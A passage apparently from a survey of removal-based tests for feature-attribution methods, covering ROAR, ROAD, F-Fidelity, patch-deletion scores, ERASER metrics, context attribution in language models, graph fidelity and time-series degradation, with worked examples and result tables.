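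### Blurred maps under ROAR and ROAD

In their main experiment, Song and colleagues processed nine kinds of map, including some baselines, in two ways. A Gaussian filter replaced each score with a weighted average of the scores around it, and max-pooling replaced it with the highest score in a 3 by 3 square. They ran the tests on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CUB-200 with 10%, 30% and 50% of the pixels removed, which gives 81 comparisons for each type of processing. They averaged every result over five trials.

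| Test | Max-pooling improved the result | Gaussian filter improved the result |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

The counts show the direction of the effect but not its size, and some of the differences were small. The comparisons also overlap, since each map appears at three levels of removal. Still, the pattern is too regular to be chance. The main exception was Grad-CAM, where the results were inconclusive. Its maps are already coarse, so a small filter changes them little.

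ROAD, which fills the removed pixels from their neighbours, showed the same bias. This is expected, because a single missing pixel has eight known neighbours and the fill can restore it almost exactly. The middle of a large gap has no known neighbours, so its original content is lost however well the mask is hidden.

Song and colleagues measured smoothness by total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring values in a mask. Smoother masks have lower total variation. For example, away from the edge of the image, a mask that removes a 2 by 2 block has eight pairs of neighbours that differ, while one that removes four isolated pixels has 16. They plotted ROAR accuracy against total variation for the unprocessed maps and fitted a straight line for each dataset and level of removal. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy that the line accounts for.

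| Share of pixels removed | CUB-200 | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 30% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

Someone who knew only how smooth each method's masks were, and nothing about the model, could have predicted most of the ROAR ranking.

### What blurring does to an explanation

The correlation alone doesn't prove that smoothness caused the differences. Objects are compact, so if a network relies on whole objects, a faithful map will also be fairly smooth. The filtering experiment is better evidence because it changes a map's smoothness and keeps the rest of the test the same.

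A blurred map can also be a better explanation than the original, even though it contains no more information. Suppose that four neighbouring pixels each have a true importance of 5, and a noisy method scores them 9, 1, 7 and 3. Replacing each score with the average of the four discards information but makes every score correct. Filtering may improve ROAR results partly for this reason, and that part of the improvement would reflect better explanations. The data processing inequality limits how much a map can reveal about the model, but it doesn't determine how close the scores are to the correct ones.

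This defence does not apply to the random block, which has no scores to make more accurate. A mask's shape can therefore improve its ROAR result even when no explanation is involved. It is still unknown how much of the gap between two real methods comes from shape and how much from better scores.

Song and colleagues would keep using ROAR and ROAD, but they advise against ranking methods by these scores alone and recommend also reporting the total variation of the masks. If the method with the lower accuracy also has much smoother masks, the ROAR result is weak evidence that its explanations are better. A tester can also create a random control by blurring random noise until its masks have the same total variation as the method's. If the method beats this control, smoothness alone does not explain its result. Song and colleagues tested only images, and they expect that the bias may differ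 for text or graphs, where neighbouring features are not interchangeable the way neighbouring pixels are.

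## Adapting the model to missing features without full retraining

With ROAR, the tester trains a new network for every attribution method, on masks derived from the scores under test. The tester can instead train a single model on inputs with randomly chosen features missing, or fine-tune an existing one, which means continuing its training, usually for a shorter time. The tester can then use this model to test every attribution method. The model also cannot learn the class from the shape of the training masks, because random masks have nothing to do with the class. How closely the adapted model resembles the one that the scores explain depends on the procedure.

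### F-Fidelity

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the explained model, then keeps the removals in the test as small as those in the fine-tuning.

1. Fine-tune the copy on training inputs from which up to a fraction $\beta$ of the features, chosen at random, are missing. The default $\beta$ is 10%.
2. Score each test input and take the $s$ features with the highest scores.
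3. Remove a random half of them, but never more than $\beta$ of the whole input, and check whether the copy still predicts the correct class.
4. Repeat step 3 with 50 random draws and average the results.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the features outside the top $s$.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with $s$ from 5% to 95% of the input.

FFid⁺ is the accuracy on intact inputs minus the accuracy after the tester removes some of the top features, and higher is better. FFid⁻ is the same difference for the remaining features, and lower is better. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 pixels, so under a 10% limit the tester can remove at most 102. If $s$ is 100, the tester removes half of the top 100 pixels, which is 50. If $s$ is 512, half would be 256, so the tester removes only 102.

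The test measures the output of the fine-tuned copy, but the scores explain the original model. The table gives the percentage accuracy of both models with no features missing and with a random 10% missing.

| Data and model | Original, intact | Original, 10% missing | Copy, intact | Copy, 10% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs), ResNet | 73.2 | 41.8 | 73.1 | 73.0 |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 50.3 | 39.9 | 46.9 | 47.3 |
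| Boiler (sensor readings), LSTM | 80.1 | 61.5 | 77.2 | 73.2 |
| SST-2 (film reviews), LSTM | 82.5 | 79.8 | 82.7 | 79.2 |

Fine-tuning removed almost all of the ResNet's 31-percentage-point drop. On film reviews, the drop was small even before fine-tuning, and Zheng and colleagues recommend a simpler deletion test for models that are already this robust.

The copy can match the original's accuracy while using different features, so Zheng and colleagues also measured how often the two models made the same prediction. With larger values of $\beta$, the copy handled missing pixels better but agreed less with the original, so the researchers favour a moderate value.

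Redundant features remain a problem. In the ice-cream example, fine-tuning on rows in which the Celsius value is sometimes missing would train the copy to use Fahrenheit instead. Removing Celsius would then have little effect on the copy, although the original model uses only Celsius.

The training and test masks also match only in the number of missing pixels. Fine-tuning removes pixels scattered over the whole image, while the test removes up to half of the pixels in the highlighted area and none elsewhere. A compact map can therefore still produce a pattern of missing pixels that was rare during fine-tuning.

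### How well F-Fidelity recovers a known order

To check the test, Zheng and colleagues took the scores of one attribution method and mixed in random noise at six levels, from none to nothing but noise. More noise should make an explanation worse, so the correct ranking is known. The table gives the rank correlation between the correct ranking and the one each test produced when removing top features from a ResNet's inputs. A value of 1 is perfect and −1 means that the test reversed the order. (The paper reports these figures with the opposite sign.)

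| Scores and dataset | Remove all top features | ROAR | Remove a random part, no fine-tuning | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| LayerCAM, CIFAR-100 | −0.77 | −0.98 | −0.26 | 0.26 |

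Removing only a random part of the top features was enough for a perfect result in the first three rows. Fine-tuning made a difference for Grad-CAM and its relative LayerCAM on CIFAR-100, but F-Fidelity still recovered the order only partly. All four tests recovered the order on these images when they removed the low-scored features instead.

ROAR gave better scores to the noisier Grad-CAM maps. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to mask leakage and possible problems in training the new networks. The bias towards smooth masks that Song and colleagues found cannot explain the result, since noise makes a mask less smooth.

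This check shows whether a test can distinguish an explanation from a damaged version of it. Ranking two different methods is harder, because their maps may differ in smoothness or in the meaning of their signs as well as in quality. On ImageNet, Zheng and colleagues found a higher FFid⁺ for Grad-CAM (0.112) than for the plain gradient (0.067). However, they had no independent ranking to compare this with, and they fine-tuned and tested on the same 5,000 images.

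F-Fidelity can also estimate how many features matter, provided that the scores rank them correctly. Suppose an input has 1,000 features, of which 200 are equally important and the rest irrelevant, and $\beta$ is 5%, so the tester may remove at most 50. As $s$ grows to 100, the tester removes more important features, and FFid⁺ rises. From 100 to 200 it stays level, because the tester always removes 50 important features. Beyond 200, some of the 50 are irrelevant, and FFid⁺ falls. If $\beta$ is 20%, FFid⁺ is level from 200 to 400 instead. The end of the level range that stays fixed when $\beta$ changes is at the number of important features, here 200. Zheng and colleagues proved a version of this result and saw the pattern on coloured digits that filled 10% to 25% of the image, although the turns in the curve were gradual.

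Testing two methods on Tiny-ImageNet took 4,026 seconds with F-Fidelity and 7,378 with ROAR. F-Fidelity is faster because it fine-tunes the model only once, which took about 2,900 seconds, as long as one ROAR retraining. At these rates, ten methods would take about 2.3 hours with F-Fidelity and ten hours with ROAR.

### Deleting one patch at a time

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, match the training and test masks more exactly. They divide each image into 16 patches and fine-tune the model on ImageNet with one random patch set to zero in half of the training images. At test time, they delete each patch in turn and record the drop in the logit of the correct class. Their in-domain single-deletion score is

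$$\text{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} r\Big(\big(R_{m,1}, \dots, R_{m,16}\big),\; \big(\Delta_{m,1}, \dots, \Delta_{m,16}\big)\Big),$$

where $M$ is the number of images, $R_{m,p}$ is the sum of the attribution scores in patch $p$ of image $m$, $\Delta_{m,p}$ is the drop from deleting that patch, and $r$ is the Spearman rank correlation. The score is a version of Sensitivity-1 that uses patches and ranks.

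Here the scores and the drops come from the same fine-tuned model. Hesse and colleagues compared this model with the original to see whether conclusions about it also hold for the original. Fine-tuning raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on intact images from 76.1% to 76.9%. Its accuracy with the most damaging patch deleted rose from 41.9% to 54.0%, so the model had adapted to missing patches. The probability of the correct class differed by 0.049 on average between the two versions, compared with 0.133 between the ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. The two versions' Grad-CAM maps were also much closer to each other than to the VGG-16's. Fine-tuning took about seven hours.

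The ranking of attribution methods was stable, correlating at 0.996 or more between training runs, at 0.99 when random values replaced zeros, and at 0.96 with a blurred fill. The ranking without fine-tuning still correlated at 0.89 with the fine-tuned one, so for this small removal the distribution shift changed some methods' positions but not the general order.

Among methods that work on any model, Integrated Gradients with a reference image of random noise did best on the ResNet-50, with a score of only 0.25. It beat Integrated Gradients with a zero reference, even though the test filled patches with zeros. Using the same replacement value as the test does not guarantee a better score.

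Signed scores did better than their absolute values for the stronger methods, whereas ranking by magnitude had helped under ROAR. To find out why, Hesse and colleagues used the ordinary deletion test. Absolute values did better when the scores were calculated only once, but when they were recalculated after every deletion, signed scores from gradient times input and two versions of Integrated Gradients did best. They suggest that the sign matters more for small changes to the image and the magnitude more for large ones.

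Training the model on inputs with missing features does not solve the problem of interactions between features. On the three-feature model, Shapley values would score −1, as they do in Sensitivity-n with single features. Occlusion with the same patches and fill would score 1 on any model, so this test should not be used to compare it with other methods.

Hesse and colleagues also use the score to compare models. It does not depend on how confident a model is, which avoids one of the problems with AOPC. The score fell as ResNets became deeper, and it was lower for a vision transformer than for a VGG-16. BagNet-33, a network that adds up evidence from small areas of the image, had by far the highest score, 0.797. Deleting one patch from its input removes little more than that patch's own evidence, so the effect is easy to predict from separate scores for each patch. Another model may score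 low because its patches interact rather than because its explanations are faulty.

### Training the deployed model with masks

If the developer trains a model with masks from the start and deploys that model, the explained model and the tested model are the same. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, proposed this kind of solution for text classifiers, with a fixed number of masked tokens. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended it to any number of masked tokens, so a tester can remove anything from a single word to the whole text.

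They start from RoBERTa, which already has a mask token from its original training. When they fine-tune it for a task, they leave half of each batch of texts intact to preserve performance on unmasked text. For every text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and hide that share of the tokens at random.

The test then follows Recursive ROAR without the retraining, so the model stays the same throughout. The tester still recalculates the scores after hiding each 10% of the tokens, which deals with redundancy. However, only the first round tests the model's explanation of the complete text, because the later scores are calculated on texts with words missing.

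Madsen and colleagues also check whether the masked texts are familiar to the model. They record the network's internal values for randomly masked validation texts, then test whether the values for texts masked by an attribution method could come from the same distribution. A small p-value is a warning that the masked texts may be unfamiliar. A large p-value doesn't show that they are familiar, as the paper points out, because a statistical test cannot confirm that two distributions are equal. The check can still reveal a shift that users of other tests have to assume is absent, and a tester can repeat it for every attribution method and masking rate.

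They applied the procedure to 16 datasets and nine attribution methods, with five training runs each. Methods that mask tokens were generally more faithful than gradient-based ones, perhaps partly because masked training improves the explanations as well as the test. Occlusion measures how a classifier's output changes on masked inputs, which this classifier was trained to handle and an ordinary one was not.

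Because the test now takes little compute, Madsen and colleagues can also search for the masking order with the best result. This again raises the question of what an optimised order explains. Fine-tuning on random masks makes pathway rerouting less likely, but it cannot cover every pattern that a search might find. The main practical limit is that someone has to fine-tune the model this way before deploying it. A fine-tuned version of a model already in use would be another substitute for that model.

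### A separate predictor for incomplete inputs

Some attribution methods train two networks together. A selector network chooses the important features in a single step, and a predictor network predicts the class from those features alone. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that the selector can encode the prediction in its choice of features.

Suppose half of the images show cats and half show dogs. A selector could keep a single background pixel, in the top left corner for cats and in the bottom right for dogs. The predictor would learn to read the class from the pixel's position and be right every time, although the pixel has nothing to do with either animal. This is mask leakage again, but here training rewards it.

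Jethani and colleagues propose a test called EVAL-X, which uses a new predictor trained to estimate the class from any subset of the features. Because the training subsets are random, the position of a pixel carries no information about the class. Given one background pixel, this predictor can do no better than chance, so accuracy in the example falls from 100% to 50%, and the drop reveals the code. Jethani and colleagues report that EVAL-X can detect such encoding. They also built REAL-X, an attribution method based on the same principle, and had radiologists evaluate its explanations.

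The test evaluates the new predictor, which learns from the data independently of any classifier being explained. This predictor would forecast ice-cream sales equally well from the Fahrenheit column alone or the Celsius column alone. An explanation that named Fahrenheit would therefore score as well as one that named Celsius, whichever column the original model used. Training the predictor to reproduce the original model's forecasts would not help, because either column determines those forecasts too.

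A predictor of this kind is also hard to make accurate on every subset of features, because twenty features have about a million subsets and an image has far more. If the predictor is inaccurate on some kinds of subset, the test will underrate attribution methods that choose them.

### Fine-tuning only the classification head

Cai and colleagues limit how far the model can change by freezing every layer of the network being explained except the last, the classification head, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. They propose two tests, to be run together.

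- In KAFT-C (keep and fine-tune the classification head), the tester keeps the highest-scored pixels and replaces the rest. Higher accuracy is better.
- In |RAFT-C|, the tester replaces the pixels with the largest absolute scores. Lower accuracy is better.

For both, the tester scores 10% of the training images, alters them, fine-tunes the head on the altered images, and measures accuracy on altered test images. Cai and colleagues do this with 10% to 90% of the pixels replaced, average over five repetitions, and summarize the results with the area between the two accuracy curves.

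The tested model is thus the body of the original network with a new last layer. If the body discards the information in a redundant feature, the new layer cannot recover it, so the tests are less sensitive to redundant features that the original model ignored. However, the new layer may start to use information that the body computes but the old layer ignored. Mask leakage can also occur, because the training masks again depend on the scores.

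Freezing the body also leaves much of the accuracy loss from distribution shift uncorrected. On CIFAR-10 with a random 90% of the pixels replaced, accuracy was 63% after full retraining, 42% after fine-tuning the whole network, and 19% after fine-tuning only the head.

Cai and colleagues claim a 100-fold speed-up over full retraining. They base this figure on using a tenth of the training data for a tenth of the epochs (passes through the data), so it is a reduction in the number of training examples processed, not a measured time. Their three small experiments trained the head for ten epochs instead of 30, 80 and 300, which reduces the number of examples processed by factors of 30, 80 and 300. The computation needed for the attribution scores falls only about tenfold for the training images and does not fall for the test images. With slow attribution methods, this step may take up most of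 the computation.

As a check, Cai and colleagues compared the rankings with those from keep-and-retrain on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10. Integrated Gradients ranked first on all three datasets under both KAFT-C and full retraining. With 90% of the pixels replaced, its accuracies under KAFT-C were 96%, 32% and 36%, compared with 33%, 19% and 15% for random selection. RAFT-C distinguished the methods less clearly at that level. On CIFAR-10, all three attribution methods gave slightly higher accuracy than random removal, perhaps because accuracy had little further to fall.

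### Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 and Swin-T

Because this adaptation takes little compute, Cai and colleagues could test six attribution methods on ImageNet with two pretrained networks, ResNet-50 and the transformer Swin-T. Expected Gradients is a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many reference inputs, and smoothed Integrated Gradients adds noise to the points along the path. The table shows accuracy in per cent with 40% of the pixels replaced.

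| Ranking | ResNet-50, KAFT-C | ResNet-50, \|RAFT-C\| | Swin-T, KAFT-C | Swin-T, \|RAFT-C\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.3 | 43.3 | 51.6 | 51.6 |
| Gradient | 36.4 | 32.7 | 49.7 | 54.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.0 | 22.6 | 43.8 | 29.8 |
| Gradient times input | 46.2 | 29.2 | 55.9 | 53.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.9 | 25.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |
| Expected Gradients | 51.1 | 25.2 | 67.8 | 50.4 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 57.6 | 22.3 | 69.3 | 38.5 |

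On the ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients separates useful pixels from useless ones, and the two tests differ by 26 percentage points. On Swin-T they differ by only 2.5 points, and removing the highest-scoring pixels does less damage than removing random ones. Cai and colleagues call this a performance collapse.

The two tests need separate columns because SmoothGrad is worse than random in KAFT-C on both networks but among the best in |RAFT-C|. KAFT-C uses signed scores, which puts gradient maps at a disadvantage, as in keep-and-retrain.

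Cai and colleagues offer two explanations for the collapse. One is saturation. If the output stays nearly flat along most of the path from the reference to the image, most of the gradients that the method averages come from the flat part and carry little information about the features. As evidence, they note that Integrated Gradients did about as well on Swin-T as gradient times input, which uses only the gradient at the image.

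The other explanation is cancellation between features. For $f = (x_1 - x_2)^2$ at $(1, 1)$ with a reference of $(0, 0)$, the two features are equal everywhere on the straight path, so both gradients are zero. Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score of 0, although removing either one alone changes the output from 0 to 1. Cai and colleagues suggest averaging over several paths, and they believe the added noise in the smoothed version does this.

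That remedy does not work on their own example. If $x_1$ changes first, it scores +1 and $x_2$ scores −1. If $x_2$ changes first, the signs reverse, so the average is again 0 for both. Random noise along the path also averages to 0. The smoothed version clearly did better on Swin-T, but this example does not explain why, and Cai and colleagues did not test either explanation directly.

The failure of Integrated Gradients on Swin-T could also come from a fault in the test. The researchers took the method's success on the small datasets as a sign that their tests work, but blamed the method when it failed on Swin-T. Their evidence includes pictures in which Integrated Gradients gives high scores to areas that look uninformative, though a model may rely on such areas. Hesse and colleagues' results suggest that the method can work on transformers. On another transformer, ViT-B/16, Integrated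 Gradients with a random-noise reference shared first place in the single-deletion test. Running the single-deletion test on Swin-T with several reference images would help show whether the zero reference, the network or the frozen layers caused the collapse.

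## Running the tests on text, graphs, time series and tables

Most of the evidence so far comes from images, where a tester can overwrite some pixels and still have an image of the same size. In other kinds of data, the tester first has to decide what a feature is and what it means to remove one.

| Data | Usual feature | Usual removal | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | A word or token | Delete it, mask it or put another word there | The rest may mean something else |
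| Prompt to a language model | A token, sentence or passage | Delete it and rescore the original response | The model may already know what the passage contains |
| Graph | An edge or node | Delete it | The remaining graph may be impossible |
| Time series | A time step or segment | Overwrite it with zero, a mean or noise | The fill may resemble one of the classes |
| Table | One column's value in a row | Use the value from another row, or an average | The new row may contradict itself |

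### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two common scores for text classifiers are comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined for a benchmark of seven text datasets. Let $m(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class for a text $x$, and let $r$ be the rationale, the words that the explanation picks out. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r).$$

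Suppose an explanation of a positive film review picks out "acting" and "superb". The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Text the classifier receives | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| The plot is thin but the acting is superb | 0.90 |
| The plot is thin but the is | 0.25 |
| acting superb | 0.85 |

Comprehensiveness is $0.90 - 0.25 = 0.65$, and higher is better. Sufficiency is $0.90 - 0.85 = 0.05$, and lower is better, because it measures how much the classifier's output drops when its input is only the rationale. Some later papers reverse the sign of sufficiency, so readers need to check which version a paper uses.

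An attribution method gives every token a score, so the tester has to choose how many of the top tokens count as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues either use the average length of the rationales that people marked in the dataset or, as AOPC does, average the results over several cutoffs, in their case the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. The number of tokens in each percentage varies widely between datasets. The top 1% is about 48 tokens in their clinical trial articles, which average 4,761 tokens, while even the top 5% is less than one token in their shortest texts, which average 16.

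On the clinical-trial articles, attention weights matched the passages people had marked far better than gradients or LIME did (0.506 against 0.016 and 0.014). But the comprehensiveness of attention was −0.002, about the same as for random tokens. Plausibility and faithfulness can therefore differ widely, although the classifier was poor (its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.43) and may have made little use of the marked evidence.

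LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on the other six datasets. It computes its scores from predictions for altered texts, so it measures effects much like those in the test. On pairs of sentences, the words chosen by attention had a sufficiency of 0.583, worse than the 0.487 for the random control.

### Deleting, masking or replacing a token

If a tester deletes "not" from "The film is not bad", the classifier receives a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. The change in its output reflects both its dependence on "not" and its response to a plainly negative sentence. Deletion also shifts every later word one position earlier, which can affect a network that uses word positions.

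Replacing "not" with a mask token keeps the other words in place and doesn't make the sentence assert the opposite. But the examples used to train an ordinary classifier on its task may never have included that token, so the classifier's response may be partly due to distribution shift. Masking makes most sense for a classifier trained on randomly masked texts.

Replacing "not" with another word avoids the unfamiliar token but adds a new meaning. A random word may produce nonsense, and "really" would make the review more negative. A language model that fills the gap from context might put "not" back, which would hide the classifier's dependence on it, just as a generated fill can restore a dog's ear in an image.

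Tokens also don't always match words. If a tokeniser splits "unwatchable" into "un" and "watchable", removing "un" leaves a positive word. Testers who want to know which words matter should add up the scores within each word and remove the whole word.

### Raising the scores without better explanations

A developer can raise both scores without changing a model's predictions or explanations on normal text. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, did this by wrapping a classifier in a second network that recognises the inputs used in the test. The wrapper handles three cases:

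- For a normal text, it returns the original classifier's prediction.
- For a rationale on its own, it gives the predicted class a probability of 1.
- For a text with the rationale missing, it gives that class a probability of 0.

On film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of attention from 0.18 to 0.89 and that of Integrated Gradients from 0.26 to 0.83. Random words scored 0.65 with the wrapper, well above LIME's 0.38 without it. (The published table gives identical figures for random words on two datasets, so one set may be a copying error.) Sufficiency hardly changed on the film reviews, because the classifier's average confidence was already 85.8% when it was given only the rationale.

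The high scores describe the wrapped classifier correctly, since its output does change when the rationale is missing, but that behaviour is irrelevant to how it classifies normal text. The result is a strong reason not to use these scores to compare models that developers could have tuned for the benchmark. It is a weaker objection to comparing attribution methods on one model that nobody has tuned this way, though distribution shift can still affect the ranking.

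Hsia and colleagues also report two simple methods that encode the label in the choice of words and get optimal scores from EVAL-X, the test with a separate predictor. This undermines the claim that EVAL-X can detect such encoding.

### Prompts and passages in language models

A generative language model produces a text instead of a class probability. If the tester removed part of the prompt and generated a new response, the wording might change even if the answer stayed the same. Testers therefore usually keep the original response and measure how likely the model is to produce it from the altered prompt. For a response $y_1, \dots, y_T$ and a prompt $X$, the log-probability is

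$$\log p(Y \mid X) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid X, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The model scores each token given the earlier tokens of the response, which can reveal what the tester removed. Suppose the prompt states that a meeting is in Lisbon, and the response mentions Lisbon three times. Without that statement, the first "Lisbon" becomes unlikely, but the model can predict the other two from the first, so most of the drop in the response's score comes from a single token.

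Averaging over tokens can hide such a drop in a long response. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses the length-normalised likelihood, $\exp\big(\tfrac{1}{T}\log p(Y \mid X)\big)$, for its deletion and insertion curves on models that reason about images and text. Suppose every token in a response has a probability of 0.9, and removing a passage lowers one of them to 0.01. The log-probability of the response falls by 4.5 whatever its length. The normalised likelihood falls from 0.9 to 0.29 for a four-token response, but only to 0.86 for a 100-token one.

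The same paper rescales each curve so that it runs from 1 for the intact prompt to 0 for the fully altered one, and replaces each point on the deletion curve with the lowest value so far. If the rescaled likelihoods were 1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0, the curve would become 1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0. This removes the recovery to 0.7, so a ranking that causes one early dip by accident is scored as if the likelihood had stayed low.

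*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) reports the relative change in the log-probability of the response after removing the context that an attribution method selected. The experiments used 1,000 examples from each of two datasets, with the language models Vicuna and Llama-3-8B. The change was large for both models, and the paper concludes that the attributions are reliable. However, the relative change depends on the starting value. A fall from −2 to −4 is a change of 100%, and a fall from −50 to −52 is a change of 4%, although both make the response about seven times less likely. A large change is convincing only if removing random context of the same length produces a much smaller one.

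*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) defines the influence of tokens on the response as the effect of removing them, so a removal test directly checks whether a method that needs less compute estimates that influence. According to the paper, earlier attribution methods based on attention were accurate for some language models and highly inaccurate for others, so a good result on one model may not carry over to another. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores a prompt token by the log ratio of the response's probability with and without that token's information. Like occlusion, this score should do well on a single-feature removal test almost by construction.

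### When the model already knows the answer

A passage in a prompt can also be redundant with what a language model learned in training, so removing it may not change the output. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a passage about a function in an older version of a programming library. The passage supports the answer but may get a score near zero because the model already knows the function.

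They consider this a failure because a user checking the answer needs to find the supporting passage. But a score near zero is correct if the question is what this model's output depends on. The disagreement is about whether attribution should identify what influenced the output or what supports the answer, and a test based on log-probability can only measure influence.

Trinh and colleagues therefore use the accuracy of the model's answers. They compare four conditions: no context, the full context, only the top $k$ passages, and everything except the top $k$. They then calculate the share of the full context's benefit that the top passages provide on their own and the share that is lost without them. The score is the geometric mean of these two ratios. If accuracy is 40% without context, 60% with the full context, 55% with only the top passages and 50% without them, the ratios are 0.75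 and 0.5, and the score is 0.61.

The table gives their scores for four attribution methods on Llama 3 8B, before any fine-tuning.

| Method | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| AttriBoT | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| TracLLM | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

A different method scores best in each column, so the ranking depends on the number of passages. The differences may also be unreliable. All the underlying ratios except TokenShapley's are multiples of one eighth, which suggests that the context changed only a few answers.

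Trinh and colleagues also compared the rankings of passages before and after fine-tuning the model on some of the same material. For Llama, the overlap was between 0.36 and 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings. They argue that a faithful method should give the same ranking both times. However, fine-tuning changes what the model relies on, so a method that describes each model correctly may have to rank the passages differently.

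### Fidelity-plus and fidelity-minus for graphs

The features of a graph are usually its edges or nodes. In a molecule, for example, nodes are atoms and edges are the bonds between them. If $G$ is the graph, $S$ the part that the explanation selects, and $f$ the probability of the predicted class, the two standard scores are

$$\text{fidelity}^+ = f(G) - f(G \setminus S), \qquad \text{fidelity}^- = f(G) - f(S).$$

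Fidelity-plus is comprehensiveness for graphs, and higher is better. Fidelity-minus is sufficiency, and lower is better.

A model that detects six-atom rings might output a probability of 0.9 when the molecule contains one and 0.1 when it does not.

| Molecule and explanation | Fidelity-plus | Fidelity-minus |
|---|---|---|
| One ring, explanation names all six edges | 0.8 | 0 |
| One ring, explanation names one of its edges | 0.8 | 0.8 |
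| Two separate rings, explanation names one ring | 0 | 0 |

Removing a single edge opens the ring, so an explanation that includes only a sixth of the ring gets the same fidelity-plus score as a complete one. With two rings, a correct explanation that includes only one gets no credit, because the other ring remains after the first is removed. Fidelity-minus avoids both mistakes, but an explanation that includes every edge in the graph would also get a perfect score of 0. Testers therefore also report the explanation's size. Dembinsky and colleagues list a survey of explanations for graph networks that includes sparsity alongside fidelity for this purpose.

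Removing edges may leave a graph unlike any in the training data, even though a missing edge seems a natural replacement value because most pairs of nodes have no edge between them. For a model trained on molecules, every training graph is in one piece. Removing the six bonds of a ring can leave loose atoms and carbon atoms with too few bonds, which do not occur in stable molecules.

Graph networks respond strongly to such changes because each node repeatedly combines information from its neighbours. If a network adds up the neighbours' values, and an atom's three neighbours each contribute 1, removing two edges lowers the sum from 3 to 1. After several layers, the change also affects atoms several steps away. A lower probability may therefore mean that the ring mattered or that the training data contained no atoms like these. This problem especially affects fidelity-minus, because it keeps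 only a small fragment of the graph.

Fine-tuning the network on graphs with randomly missing edges should reduce the distribution shift. Some shift is likely to remain, as with compact maps in F-Fidelity, because explanations often select one connected piece of the graph rather than scattered edges.

### Time series

In a time series, the feature is usually one time step. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, tested five attribution methods on four datasets and two networks. They replaced up to half of the time steps in both removal orders and calculated the degradation score. Like the symmetric relevance gain, this score is the difference between the two curves. A random order should score about zero.

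Changing the replacement value could reverse the ranking. The table shows the scores for one network, InceptionTime, on sensor recordings from semiconductor manufacturing. The data had been standardised, so zero is also the average value.

| Attribution method | Filled with random noise | Filled with zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient SHAP | 0.177 | 0.050 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.119 | 0.044 |
| Gradient | 0.016 | 0.024 |
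| Integrated Gradients | −0.098 | 0.079 |
| Occlusion | −0.204 | 0.278 |

Occlusion is last with noise and first with zeros. A tester who used only noise would conclude that it ranks the time steps backwards.

The results also depended on the class. To show this, Baer and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the mean score. For two classes, the penalty is half the difference between their scores, so the adjusted score equals the worse class's score when both classes have the same number of recordings. They used 300 recordings per class where possible. On FordA, a dataset of engine noise, occlusion had a mean score of 0.205 and an adjusted score of −0.001 when zeros replaced the removed values. One class therefore scored about 0.41, while for the other the order of removal made no difference. The replacements with the best averages often had the largest gaps between classes.

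Baer and colleagues suggest that networks associate certain values with a class. If a network associates zeros with class 0, overwriting parts of a class 0 recording with zeros will not lower the prediction, however good the explanation is. Another possible cause is that a class is defined by the absence of something. If a network predicts "no fault" whenever it finds no sign of a fault, removing parts of a fault-free recording cannot create a fault. The low score would then be due to the task, and no attribution method could improve it.

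*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) builds eight artificial datasets to test whether removal scores agree with known answers. Each series has 150 time steps of noise with a signal added at a random position. The two classes have the same kind of signal but differ in its strength or length. The paper compares the degradation score with how well the attribution scores pick out the time steps that contain the signal.

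The two measures often ranked the two classes in opposite order. Attributions located the signal better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, but the degradation score was higher for class 0 in six. Within each class, the correlation between the measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

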